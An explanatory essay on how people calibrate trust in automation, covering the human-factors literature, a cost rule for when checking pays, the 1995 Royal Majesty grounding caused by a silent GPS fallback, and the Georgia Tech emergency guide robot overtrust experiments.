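# Trust in autonomous devices: how users form it, revise it and set its limits

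## Trust, reliance and when to check a device

An autonomous device carries out a task for a person without needing an instruction at each step. Examples include ships' autopilots, insulin pumps, household robots and software agents. Few users understand these devices well enough to predict everything they will do, so users have to decide how much to let a device do on its own and how closely to watch it. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have examined these decisions since the 1980s, at first mainly among pilots and industrial plant operators.

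Adaptive cruise control is an everyday example of how trustworthiness, trust and reliance differ. The driver picks a speed and the car holds it, slowing down to keep a safe distance from the vehicle in front. The driver still steers, and has to take over when the sensors cannot handle the conditions. The system's trustworthiness is how well it keeps its distance on a particular road in particular weather. Trust is the driver's attitude towards the system. Reliance is what the driver does with it, from switching it on to looking away from the road.

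How much people trust a device does not always match how much they rely on it. A driver who trusts cruise control may leave it off in town because setting it takes more effort than it saves. Another driver has little trust in it but switches it on at the end of a long day, because they trust their tired reflexes even less. The difference matters to researchers because they can observe reliance but not trust, as Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023) point out in *Trust in automated vehicles*. Counting how often drivers switch on cruise control measures their reliance on it, which may depend more on traffic than on their attitude to the system.

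Most researchers in the field use the definition of trust from Lee and See's (2004) literature review, *Trust in automation*. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Other scholars define it as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, or as the act of doing so. Lee and See prefer "attitude" because they follow a model from social psychology in which beliefs feed attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour if circumstances allow. Defining trust as behaviour confuses it with other influences on behaviour, such as workload or lack of time.

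### What users judge, and how well

Lee and See say that users judge a device's performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the device does and has done, including how reliably and predictably. Process is how it works and whether that suits the situation, such as whether its sensors can follow a car round a tight bend in fog. Purpose is why the designers built it and whether the user is using it for that. A driver who has watched cruise control brake smoothly behind other cars a hundred times may judge its performance correctly but still mistake its purpose by expecting it to stop at a red light.

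Trust between people often starts from a track record and ends in something like faith, but trust in devices can develop in the reverse order. In one experiment that Lee and See describe, operators who had read a description of the automation's purpose began with a high level of faith in it, though they had little experience of how it performed. This is reasonable, since a new user has a manual but no experience with the device. But trust that rests on a single basis is fragile, and a user who knows only what a device is for has little reason to keep trusting it when it fails.

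Trust is calibrated when it matches the device's trustworthiness. Overtrust is more trust than the device merits, and undertrust is less. Lee and See also ask for good resolution, which means that large differences in capability produce large differences in trust. A driver can be right on average and still miss such differences. Suppose a system copes with 99 percent of situations on a motorway and 70 percent on a mountain road, but the driver's confidence falls only from 9 out of 10 to 8.5. The driver's trust has poor resolution because it barely changes despite the large drop in capability.

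Specificity describes how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. With high functional specificity, a driver's trust in a car's cruise control is independent of their trust in its parking assistant. With high temporal specificity, trust changes with the device's capability, dropping when the rain starts and returning when the road dries. "Case-by-case" trust here means trust that is specific in both ways and applies to one function, for one task, at one moment.

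People can trust some parts of an automated system more than others, at least to some extent. Lee and See report experiments in which a fault in one automatic controller lowered operators' trust in that controller but not in similar, independent ones. Those operators could see which controller had failed. A driver sees only one car and may find it harder to tell which part failed, and Lee and See expect this functional specificity to depend on what information reaches the user. Temporal specificity, in which trust keeps up with changes in the system's performance, seems harder to achieve, because trust falls gradually after a fault and recovers gradually after a repair. The pattern is regular enough that researchers have fitted equations to it.

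In *How Much Trust is Enough?*, Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) argue that designers should aim for the appropriate level of trust, rather than simply raising trust to get people to adopt a product. They surveyed 711 people about police facial recognition and 227 about paying by face, showed each group a video of two to four minutes, and matched scores on a trust questionnaire to phrases running from "I completely do not trust it" to "I trust it completely". They read the top answer as a possible sign of overtrust. It can only be a hint, because whether complete trust is too much depends on how well the system works, which the questionnaire does not measure and such a short video could hardly have shown. They also want users of the scale to interpret scores in context, and they accept that nobody knows quite how far a disposition to trust turns into behaviour.

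### Misuse, disuse and the layers of trust

Poor calibration can lead people to rely on automation too much or too little. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) call overreliance "misuse" and the neglect of automation that would have helped "disuse". In Lee and See's example of misuse, the pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and failed to take over even as it flew the aircraft into a crash. In their example of disuse, operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit. Parasuraman and Riley use a third term, "abuse", for when designers and managers automate a function without proper regard for how the people around it will then perform. Designers and managers can therefore contribute to misuse and disuse too.

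False alarms are a common cause of disuse, often because designers set the alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. Suppose a collision warning sounds in 99 percent of real emergencies and 1 percent of harmless situations, and that one situation in a thousand is a real emergency. Over 100,000 situations, it sounds in 99 emergencies and 999 harmless situations, so about one alarm in eleven is real. A driver who learns to ignore the warning has judged its record fairly accurately but may still be worse off, because heeding one real warning can prevent more harm than ten false ones cause.

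Disuse also tends to last. A user who switches off a device that steers, pumps or brakes no longer sees how well it works, so they don't notice if it is repaired or improved. Lee and See suggest that this can widen small differences in initial trust, because one person tries the device, sees it work and comes to rely on it, while another with slightly less trust never gets that evidence. Misuse also reinforces itself, because users check a device less after a long run of success.

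A widely used model by Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir helps explain those initial differences by dividing trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation, which varies with age, culture and personality. Situational trust depends on current conditions, such as the weather, the manoeuvre and the person's confidence in taking over. Learned trust comes from knowledge of the particular system. People form the initial part of it from manuals, news and other people's stories, and the dynamic part grows during use.

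Walker and colleagues describe a road study of adaptive cruise control that shows how trust changes with experience. Fifteen drivers who had never used the system read the relevant section of the owner's manual and then drove a set route ten times over two months. Their trust climbed steeply after the first drive, levelled off by the fifth and never fell substantially. By the end, their understanding of the system no longer included limitations they had read about but never met on the road. Ten drives on one route are weak evidence about any other route, which is why Walker and colleagues want researchers to measure experience by the range of situations a driver has met rather than by hours or kilometres.

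They also criticise the model because situational trust and learned trust both come from experience, and researchers use the two terms interchangeably, which has confused the literature. They propose separating expectations, which a person has before using a particular system, from calibration, which happens during use. That division fits the cruise control study better, since the interesting change there was in what the drivers expected after they stopped being surprised.

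### When a check pays

A driver who knew exactly how often cruise control fails would still have to decide whether to keep watching it. A simple rule helps. Let p be the chance of a fault, d the chance that a check catches the fault if there is one, L the loss the fault would cause, and c the cost of checking, in the same units as L. Without a check, the expected loss is p × L. With a check, the user pays c and suffers the loss only when the check misses the fault, so the expected total is c + p × (1 − d) × L. The second figure is smaller than the first when

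p × d × L > c.

The rule assumes that a user who finds a fault can fix it in time and without much effort or expense. Checking is less useful to the extent that the user can't.

Suppose a check catches every fault (d = 1), a missed fault causes a loss of L = 1,000, and checking uses c = 1 in the same units. If the chance of a fault is 1 in 500, the check prevents an average loss of 2, so it is worth making. If the chance is 1 in 5,000, it prevents an average loss of 0.2 and is not worth making. The break-even point is 1 in 1,000. Someone who doesn't check a very reliable device may therefore be acting sensibly.

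The difficulty is knowing which fault probability, p, applies. Suppose it rains on one trip in ten, and that the chance of a fault is 1 in 500 in rain and 1 in 50,000 in the dry. The average over all trips is about 1 in 4,600. A driver who uses that average will never check, which is the wrong decision on every rainy trip, even though the driver's trust is perfectly calibrated to the device as a whole. A driver whose trust depends on the conditions will check only in rain, when the expected benefit of checking is twice the effort.

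A check is less useful when d, the share of faults it catches, is lower. For example, a driver might glance at the dashboard light that shows cruise control is on. If the sensors lose sight of a motorcycle while the system is still running, the light does not change. Suppose the glance catches one fault in twenty, so d = 0.05, while p remains 1 in 500 and L remains 1,000. The expected loss from the fault is 2 per trip, as it was with the perfect check, but the glance now saves only 0.1 and costs 1. Even if the loss were ten times larger, the glance would only break even. Glancing more often would not help if every glance misses the same faults. The driver needs a different check, such as watching the road, or a reason to switch the system off.

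*Overtrusting robots* (Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues, 2021) cites a definition on which a person overtrusts a robot by underestimating the chance that it will make a mistake (p in this rule), the loss that would follow (L), or both. A user can also overestimate d, and that error may be harder to notice because a person who checks conscientiously and finds nothing has good reason to feel reassured.

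The rule also bears on blame. Calling someone complacent means saying that they checked too little because the device had worked well so far, which requires a standard for how much checking would have been enough. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* describes an attempt to set one for a flight simulation by scoring how participants divided their attention and comparing it with the best possible pattern. In that model the best pattern was the same however reliable the automation was, so we shouldn't assume that a more reliable device always needs less checking. The safety consultancy Aerossurance, in *Complacency*, quotes Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who object that so-called complacent behaviour may be the fault of poor system design. Their objection has merit, because designers largely determine how much effort a check takes and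 how much it can reveal. Checking also takes attention that other tasks need. Lee and See report that people caught almost all of the automation's failures when monitoring it was their only task, but fewer when they had several tasks.

When a device works through many steps, the user also has to choose when to check it. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) studies this choice for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as booking a trip or editing a set of images. Errors compound in such tasks. If each step goes right 95 percent of the time, a ten-step task goes right from start to finish only about 60 percent of the time. A user who waits until the end may have to search the whole history for the first mistake and then have the agent redo everything after it. Checking every step, however, can take as much effort as doing the job alone.

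Zhou and colleagues' model finds the schedule of checks that takes the least time overall. For each possible next checkpoint, it adds up the time to confirm the result, the time to diagnose and correct an error and redo the work, and the expected time for the rest of the task. It weights the error time by where the first error is likely to fall, and it works backwards from the last step. In a five-step example, with success rates between 70 and 90 percent, the best plan after the first step was to check at steps two, three and five. The researchers then had 48 people supervise simulated agents, both with checks along the way and with a single check at the end. Checks along the way cut completion time by 13.5 percent, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them.

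The model sets d to 1, which means that a user who looks at a result can tell whether it is right. In the same project's pilot study, however, eight people each supervised five tasks, and in 5 of the 40 trials they failed to identify an error. Three of those trials involved a cooking game. The participants saw that something had gone wrong but could not find the first mistake, because the agent had carried on and they expected it to correct itself. In the other two trials, the task was to book a hotel, and it was unclear what should count as an error.

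### Whether anyone can trust a device

Some philosophers would say most of this is not about trust. Janina Loh, in an essay for the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society's *IoT & Trust* (2017), starts with the example of someone calling a plumber. The customer expects the plumber to know how to mend a pipe, since that is part of being a plumber, but trusts the plumber to use good judgement when the case is unusual and the rules do not settle it. For Loh, trust is an optimistic attitude towards a person we consider capable of judgement, when our knowledge is incomplete.

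The argument draws on Hannah Arendt, who distinguished labour, work and action in *The Human Condition* (1958). Labour sustains life and work makes durable objects. On Loh's reading of Arendt, people can control and predict the results of both, so neither calls for trust. Action is what people do together through words and deeds. It requires judgement, and nobody can foresee where it will lead, so the people involved need to trust one another. Such trust is possible because the other person can judge. It is impossible with someone who merely follows orders, as Arendt thought Adolf Eichmann had, because such a person might do anything if told to.

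Loh treats a car as a product of work, so a driver who claims to trust it is speaking metaphorically. The driver has a justified expectation that the car will run, and trusts the people who made it to have used good judgement. Loh is less sure about machines that adapt to circumstances, such as a traffic-control system that detects the weather through its sensors and reroutes vehicles without human approval. Loh describes two options without choosing between them. One is to refuse to trust things, however sophisticated they are, in which case a machine can malfunction but only people can betray anyone. The other is to set a threshold of judgement above which a machine becomes potentially trustworthy, in which case it can also betray its user.

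Lee and See acknowledge that automation has no intentions and that loyalty and benevolence are central to trust between people. They still speak of trust in a device because it embodies its designers' intentions, because users readily attribute motives to machines and, most importantly, because the attitude affects what users do. In one experiment they report, participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand over control of a pump, either to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another operator. The same automatic controller ran the pump both times. Trust predicted the decision to hand over more strongly when participants thought they were dealing with a machine. A designer who ignores this attitude, whatever it should be called, will be worse at predicting reliance.

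The experiment also gives some support to Loh, because it indicates that trust between people, unlike trust in a device, runs in both directions. Participants' decisions to delegate to the supposed human depended on how trustworthy they thought they themselves appeared, but this had no effect when they were dealing with the machine.

For cruise control, the disagreement is mostly about words. "Justified expectation" covers performance and process well enough, and the checking rule needs only a numerical expectation. Loh's distinction still helps in deciding whom to hold responsible after a failure. It matters more when a device has to interpret what its user wants. In the hotel trials, the agent sometimes picked a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport links. A good human assistant might have done the same, but another customer might have been annoyed. Loh holds that there are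 no objective guidelines for what good judgement is or how often someone may fail at it and still deserve trust. If so, p and d have no clear values for such choices until the user has said what would count as a mistake.

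## The grounding of the Royal Majesty: a navigation failure nobody noticed

On the night of 10 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran onto a shoal east of Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, while sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board. The ship was about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, and five tugs pulled the ship free the next evening, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

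*Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, gives the fullest account. Because the ship was in international waters, the agency had no power to call witnesses or demand records and had to work from a Coast Guard inquiry. The evidence of what the officers saw and thought is therefore mostly their own testimony. The weather was clear and the sea calm, and the investigators ruled out fatigue. Apart from one cable, the engines, steering and navigation equipment all worked.

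### How the failure stayed silent

The cable joined the ship's satellite navigation (GPS) receiver to its antenna on the roof of the bridge. About 52 minutes after the ship left Bermuda, the connection separated enough to cut off the satellite signal. The signal seems to have recovered briefly, then failed for good shortly after 1 p.m. on 9 June. Investigators worked this out from an automatic logger at the back of the bridge, which recorded course and speed from the GPS. For the rest of the voyage, it recorded a course flipping between 197° and 000°, while the ship was steering about 336°.

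The receiver kept working without the satellites. Its manufacturer, Raytheon, had designed it in the 1980s, before the satellite network was fully operational, and had given it a fallback called dead reckoning. This starts from the last known position and estimates each new one from the ship's speed and heading. It does not account for wind or current, and an east-north-easterly wind was pushing the ship towards the coast. An error of 17 miles over 33 hours is an average drift of only about half a knot, on a ship making 14 to 19 knots.

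The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1995), an urgent letter to shipping organisations two months after the grounding, explains why no warning reached the crew. When the receiver switched to dead reckoning, it did four things:

- It chirped for less than a second, like a wristwatch alarm.
- It showed the letters SOL and DR on its screen, to indicate that it had no satellite position and was using dead reckoning.
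- It changed a data bit to mark the position it was sending to the autopilot as invalid.
- It closed a switch that could set off an external alarm.

The receiver stood on a chart table behind a wall, about 15 feet from the console where the officers worked, so they were unlikely to hear the chirp or see the letters. Nobody had connected an alarm to the switch. The autopilot's software did not check the data bit.

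That last gap arose because two manufacturers made different assumptions. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, expected a GPS receiver without satellites to send blank data, stop transmitting or repeat the same position, and any of these would have produced a warning on the bridge. Raytheon's receiver instead kept sending a plausible, moving position with a GPS label, and Raytheon assumed that other equipment would read the bit. The industry's data standard had no agreed way to signal to an autopilot that a receiver had switched to dead reckoning. The NTSB still thought STN Atlas should have programmed its autopilot to read the bit, since the company claimed compatibility with a standard that included it. A receiver with no fallback would have been safer here, because its failure would have been obvious.

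The autopilot also checked the GPS position against its own dead reckoning and sounded a loud alarm if the two were more than 200 metres apart. This works well while the GPS position comes from satellites. Once the receiver fell back on dead reckoning, however, both positions came from the same gyrocompass and the same speed log. They therefore had the same drift error, and the difference between them stayed at practically zero however large that error became. Even if the crew had tightened the limit to 10 metres, the smallest the autopilot allowed, the alarm would almost certainly have stayed silent.

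Another alarm was meant to sound if the ship strayed from its programmed route. It measured the distance from the route to the GPS position, so it was no use either.

The officers had some reason to rely on the 200-metre alarm, because it had usually sounded during the kind of GPS failure they knew well. The GPS position had sometimes become erratic for a few minutes, which they called "chopping". The receiver chirped and showed SOL and DR on those occasions too, but the map on the radar screen also jumped about. The officers had learned by trial and error to change the autopilot's steering mode before acknowledging the alarm, because otherwise the autopilot would accept the bad position.

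In February 1995 the company moved the antenna to reduce the chopping, and the crew complained much less about it afterwards. But the antenna cable lay unsecured on the bridge roof, where someone could trip over it, and crew members had painted over it at least twice. The NTSB could not establish what had pulled the cable loose, so we don't know whether moving the antenna helped to cause the disconnection that nobody noticed.

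### What else the officers could have checked

The captain required his officers to plot the ship's position on a paper chart every hour. They took the coordinates from the GPS, so the plots were not an independent check on the electronics. The plots agreed with the electronic map every time because both used the same wrong position.

If the officers kept to the hourly schedule, they read the receiver's screen more than thirty times while it showed SOL and DR. All of them testified that they had not noticed the letters, though they knew what the letters meant. The letters were much smaller than the normal status information, and the dead-reckoned coordinates looked exactly like satellite ones. The officers had also seen the letters many times during chopping, and the NTSB suggests that they may have learned to pay little attention to them.

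Loran-C, a system that works out position from the timing of radio signals from stations on land, offered an independent check on the GPS. The ship's receiver was working and showed the correct position after the grounding. The chief officer testified that he compared it with the GPS at 5 p.m. and 6 p.m. on the second day and found them about a mile apart. That is hard to believe, because the ship was probably more than ten miles off its route by then, and the NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately comparing the two. The second officer said that he regarded Loran-C as a backup in case the GPS failed, but a backup used that way helps only if the crew know that the GPS has failed.

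The ship also had an echo sounder to measure the depth of water under the keel. Its alarm was normally set to go off at 3 metres, but the crew had left it at zero, the setting they used in port to stop it sounding constantly. At the usual setting, it would have sounded several times before the grounding, perhaps as much as 40 minutes ahead.

Ships approaching Boston from the south follow traffic lanes marked by a line of buoys. At about 6.45 p.m. the chief officer saw a radar echo when and where he expected BA, the entrance buoy. The echo probably came from another buoy, which marked a wreck about 17 miles to the west. He could not see the buoy in the glare of the setting sun, and he did not think he needed to because the GPS and the map showed the ship on course. When the master telephoned to ask about BA, the chief officer said they had passed it and he had detected it on radar. He did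 not mention that he had never seen it, and the master did not ask.

The second officer took over at 8 p.m. and never found the next buoy, BB. The master asked about it twice, and both times the officer said he had seen it. The officer later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track", and that perhaps the radar had not picked up the buoy. The master had asked for sightings as a check on the instruments, but the officer reported a conclusion drawn from the GPS as a sighting.

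Other signs followed. At about 8.30 p.m. a lookout reported a yellow light, and soon afterwards both lookouts reported several high red lights to port. The red lights were on Nantucket, about 30 miles from the lanes and not normally visible from them. The second officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing. He was using one radar, set to a range of 6 miles. A 12-mile setting would have shown the island. Shortly after 10.10 p.m. a lookout reported blue and white water dead ahead, a sign of shallows, and again the officer did nothing.

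At 10.20 p.m. the ship swerved without warning, and the officer on watch switched to manual steering. The master ran to the bridge, turned on the other radar and saw that Nantucket was less than 10 miles away. He ordered a hard turn to starboard, but the ship ran aground at 10.25 p.m., before the helmsman could respond.

A fishing crew had tried to reach a cruise ship by radio at 8.42 p.m., giving the ship's latitude and longitude. They meant to tell its crew that large cruise ships did not usually go there. The NTSB could not confirm that the second officer was listening, but thought it would have been reasonable for him not to answer. The call did not sound urgent, and the navigation error made it seem meant for another ship, since the position it gave was some 17 miles from where he believed he was.

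### Why people stop looking

Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) had foreseen this sort of trouble in *Ironies of Automation*, which argued that automating an industrial process can enlarge the problems with its human operator rather than remove them. One of the ironies, as *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates it, is that a company installs an automatic system because it does the job more reliably or cheaply than the operator, then asks the operator to make sure it is working. Another is that the operator is left with the tasks the designer did not know how to automate, often without adequate support. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) adds that people need time to switch from monitoring a system to running it. The second officer had about five minutes between the first swerve and the grounding, during which he steered without knowing the ship's position.

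The autopilot's manufacturer knew of the problem too, and warned in its manual that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a system that performed faultlessly. Its answer was to automate the supervision as well.

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested whether people become worse at catching an automatic system's failures when its reliability stays constant. Forty people steered and managed fuel by hand in a flight simulation on a personal computer, while an automatic system corrected faults on a set of gauges. The participants had to catch the faults it missed.

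An earlier report, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), gives the details for 24 participants. Each ten-minute block had 16 faults. In the constant-reliability condition, the automation caught 14 faults (87.5 percent) in every block for half the participants and 9 (56.25 percent) for the rest. In the variable-reliability condition, it alternated between the two levels. All the participants knew that the automation was imperfect and that they had to supervise it, though the researchers also told them to focus on steering and fuel.

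In the first ten minutes, the two groups did not differ significantly in how many of the automation's missed faults they caught. In every later block, the variable-reliability group caught significantly more. Its detection rate passed 80 percent after the fourth block, while the constant-reliability group's rate stayed low. For the last 20 minutes the researchers switched the automation off. The constant-reliability group then improved but did not catch up.

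Whether the constant level was high or low made no significant difference. People who had to catch seven faults in every block seem to have been no more alert than those who had to catch two. Parasuraman and colleagues had expected constancy to matter because the psychologist Ellen Langer had argued that people who repeatedly meet something in the same form settle on a view of it and stop questioning it. But with only 24 people across these conditions, a modest effect of the level itself could easily have gone undetected.

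The ship's GPS had been in use for about three years, and apart from the chopping the officers had found it highly reliable and accurate. The experiment helps explain why they stopped comparing it with anything else, but it fits the accident imperfectly because the effect disappeared when monitoring was the participants' only task. The NTSB describes officers who had become passive monitors, and boredom may explain better than competing tasks why they didn't check the GPS on a quiet watch in calm weather. The participants also had the gauges in front of them, while the officers had to walk to another room to see the two codes that mattered.

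In a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey relate complacency to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output and neglect other evidence. They argue that attention is central to both. They find both in experts as well as novices, and conclude that simple practice does not cure complacency. The officers showed signs of both. They overlooked the letters on a screen they were reading, and the chief officer took an ambiguous radar echo for the buoy that the map had led him to expect.

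Later experiments have varied other conditions. Singh, Tiwari and Singh tested 120 non-pilots at three levels of automation reliability, after either 30 or 60 minutes of training with the automation. They define complacency as an inability to detect an automation malfunction. This is convenient to measure, but it leaves out whether the person could reasonably have detected the malfunction. An officer who watched the Royal Majesty's console continuously from Bermuda would count as complacent, because nothing on the console showed that the GPS had failed.

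### Careless officers or a hidden fault

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the officers' overreliance on the automation, the company's failure to train its officers properly, deficiencies in the bridge system and its procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on several signs that the ship was off course. It judged that good watchkeeping near land could have prevented the grounding, and that a system properly designed around its users probably would have. These judgements are compatible because the accident required several failures, and correcting one of them might have prevented it.

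The case against the officers is strongest for the last few hours. The NTSB held that a missing buoy and unfamiliar lights should have taken precedence over the display, and that the second officer should have used every means he had to verify his position. These signs look more alike in hindsight than they did at the time, when they came one by one over about two hours and most had an innocent explanation. But the second officer also told the master that he had seen a buoy he had not seen, and nothing in the design of the bridge made him do that.

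Design explains more of the failure on the first day, when the ship was in the open ocean with no buoys, shallows or land to check the instruments against. The console switched from satellite positions to dead-reckoned ones without any visible change. The wall explains why nobody heard the chirp, but it only partly excuses the officers. They went to the chart room every hour to copy down coordinates, and could easily have compared them with the position on the Loran-C receiver there.

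Three watch officers and the master all missed the fault, but this is weak evidence that any reasonable officer would have, because they had not learned the system independently. None of them had worked on a ship with an integrated bridge before, and they had learned this one largely from colleagues on board. The second officer had three weeks of such training, with no classroom course, simulator or test, and probably saw very few malfunctions in that time. The agreement between the receiver and the autopilot was weak evidence for much the same reason.

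The design account seems to better explain how the error began and grew, and the overreliance account why the ship ended up on a shoal. Neither supports simply telling officers to be more vigilant. The hourly plot, the electronic map and the 200-metre alarm all depended on the GPS, and so in the end did the reports about the buoys. Plotting the GPS position every ten minutes instead of every hour would not have revealed the error.

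Remedies for overreliance therefore have to specify what to check. In its *Safety Recommendation* (1997) to the International Council of Cruise Lines, the NTSB asked for recurrent formal training in how these systems work. It also wanted officers to use landmarks and navigational aids, rely on more than one source of position, and tell the master when they failed to see an expected aid. These measures would probably have helped near Nantucket, but they depend on people doing extra work on every voyage to guard against a failure most of them will never see.

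Other remedies focus on the equipment. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997) to the Coast Guard called for international standards requiring bridge systems to compare positions from several independent receivers and warn the crew of any large discrepancy. It also called for manufacturers to analyze how each part could fail and what would follow, and to repeat the analysis if necessary once they knew exactly what other equipment the ship would carry. Aircraft designers typically did this already, and the agency thought such an analysis would probably have exposed the problem.

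Even a rough comparison with Loran-C could have revealed the error. The navigator expected the two systems to differ by up to a mile in the open sea near Bermuda, so a limit of 200 metres on the difference would have caused constant false alarms there. But if the ship drifted at a steady half a knot, a two-mile limit would have set off an alarm after about four hours, more than a day before the grounding.

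The NTSB also recommended alarms that keep sounding until someone silences them. Such an alarm on the GPS receiver would have alerted the officers soon after they left Bermuda. It would presumably also have sounded whenever chopping occurred, so how long the officers kept taking it seriously would have depended on how well the company had fixed the chopping.

After the accident, the company replaced the receiver with one that had no dead-reckoning mode. When the new receiver lost the satellite signal, it sent blank position data, which should have set off the autopilot's alarm at once.

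## The emergency guide robot: what people do after seeing a robot fail

In an experiment at the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech), people saw a robot lose its way and still followed it when a fire alarm went off a few minutes later. Most of them said afterwards that they had noticed the robot's error, whereas the officers of the Royal Majesty did not know that their GPS had failed.

Paul Robinette and colleagues ran the experiment to find out whether people would trust a robot to guide them out of a burning building. Such a robot could be useful. Alan Wagner, who worked on the Georgia Tech experiment, points out in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2021) that exit signs cannot respond to changes in an emergency and that people are often slow to leave. After the World Trade Center bombing in 1993, some people were still at their desks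 six hours into the evacuation. Wagner thinks a robot might get such people moving.

### The experiment

The researchers recruited 42 volunteers, mostly college students, for a main study and several small follow-ups. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), each volunteer followed a brightly coloured robot, labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side, to a conference room, where they filled in a survey and read a magazine article. They knew the researchers were testing how well the robot guided people, but not that there would be an alarm. A hidden researcher steered the robot.

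The main study had 26 participants. The robot went straight to the conference room for 13 of them, but for the other 13 it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. Once a participant was in the conference room, the researchers closed the door and filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off a smoke alarm. The participant opened the door and saw the smoke and the robot, now lit with red LEDs and pointing with white arms to an exit at the back of the building. The participant could also leave through the door they had come in by, which had exit signs.

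*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), the team's paper, reports that all 26 people who left the conference room and whose data counted followed the robot. Ubergizmo (2016) reports that 30 people took part, but that the researchers excluded two for unrelated reasons and two others stayed in the room.

Only 13 people had seen the robot perform badly. If one in five people would refuse to follow such a robot, a group of 13 would still include no refusers about one time in 18. But the result does rule out the large drop the researchers had expected.

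The researchers then tested worse failures on another 16 people. For five of them, the robot stopped on the way to the conference room and an experimenter said it had broken down. All five followed it in the emergency, Computerworld reports. In *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, Wagner describes another condition in which five people encountered an immobilised robot. The published totals differ by one person, so it seems that either four or five of them followed its directions or stayed with it. Bioscience Technology's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016) quotes Robinette as saying that 37 of the 42 volunteers followed the robot, two waited with it and three left by the marked exit. In *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon*, Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2018) count one more person as following or waiting.

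For the last six people, the robot pointed to a dark room with furniture blocking the way in. Gizmodo reports that two squeezed past a couch into the room, two stood beside the robot until the researchers came to get them, and two left by the marked exit. All six said later that they would not trust the robot again. In a passage quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, the researchers write that errors during the emergency itself were the only thing they found that convinced participants not to follow the robot.

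### Did the participants trust the robot?

The researchers called this overtrust. Wagner said that people seem to believe robots know more about the world than they do. But people can follow a robot without trusting it, and the experiment does not rule out several other explanations.

Participants may have guessed that the fire was staged. Wagner's slides show low scores for realism. Some participants dismissed the risk as part of the experiment, and others said they had seen and smelled the smoke but did not feel in immediate danger. Someone who thinks there is no fire has little to lose by following a robot, so following it takes little trust. Wagner and colleagues reply that people followed the robot whether or not they said the experiment seemed realistic. This is weak evidence because nearly everyone followed, so there was hardly any difference in behaviour for realism to explain.

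They may also have been obeying the experimenters, who had told them to follow this robot a few minutes earlier. The team suggests that some people followed out of politeness, or because they thought they had to follow it to finish the experiment. Other experiments show that people will go along with a robot they doubt. Wagner and colleagues describe one in which a robot asked people to let it into a locked dormitory. Of the 15 who thought it might be carrying a bomb, 13 let it in. Aroyo and colleagues describe another, by Maha Salem and colleagues, in which a robot behaved erratically and then made odd requests, some of which involved damaging property or giving away information. Participants judged the erratic robot less reliable and less trustworthy, but this did not affect whether they did what it asked.

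Of the Georgia Tech participants who were asked, 81 percent indicated that following the robot meant they trusted it. Wagner and colleagues suspect that the participants worked out their attitude afterwards from what they had done, so these answers don't establish whether they trusted the robot when they followed it.

Wagner and colleagues are most worried by the explanation that many participants did not realise they had a choice. Survey answers indicate that many never noticed the exit sign and concentrated almost entirely on the robot. The team's definition of trust requires a person to recognise an alternative, so they concede that it is "open to debate" whether trust was involved at all.

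This explanation is incomplete, because every participant knew one way out, the marked door they had just walked in through. Evacuees tend to leave by the door they came in by, but these participants followed the robot instead. However, smoke filled the hallway they had come through. Gizmodo reasonably suggests that participants might have expected the robot to know the best exit, for instance if the fire was near the entrance.

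Following the robot in the main study was easier to defend than the headlines suggested. Looking round for an exit sign would have taken only a second or two, but it would have shown people that there was another exit, not which exit was safer. In the dark-room condition, people could see through the doorway that something was wrong, yet four of the six still went in or waited. That is the most worrying result, though six people are far too few to tell how common such behaviour is. A comparison group guided by a person or a plain illuminated arrow would also have helped show whether people were responding to the robot itself or just to being pointed in a direction.

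In simulations, people treated a robot that was a bad escort as a bad emergency guide. A reader commenting on Schneier's *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust* (2016) had objected that the robot's first failure was irrelevant, because the sign on its side said it was an emergency guide and escorting people to a meeting was a secondary function. The simulations answer this objection better than the fact that both tasks involve finding the way through a building.

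### Simulated fires and later evacuations

In *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2015), people recruited online moved through a virtual office on their own computers. A robot led them to a meeting room, either directly or by a detour through another room. They then read that a fire alarm had gone off and that they would not survive unless they got out quickly. The robot pointed to an unmarked exit, while a sign pointed to another exit about as far away. Of the 56 people whose robot had taken the direct route, 71 percent chose the exit it pointed to, compared with 24 percent of the 58 whose robot had taken the detour.

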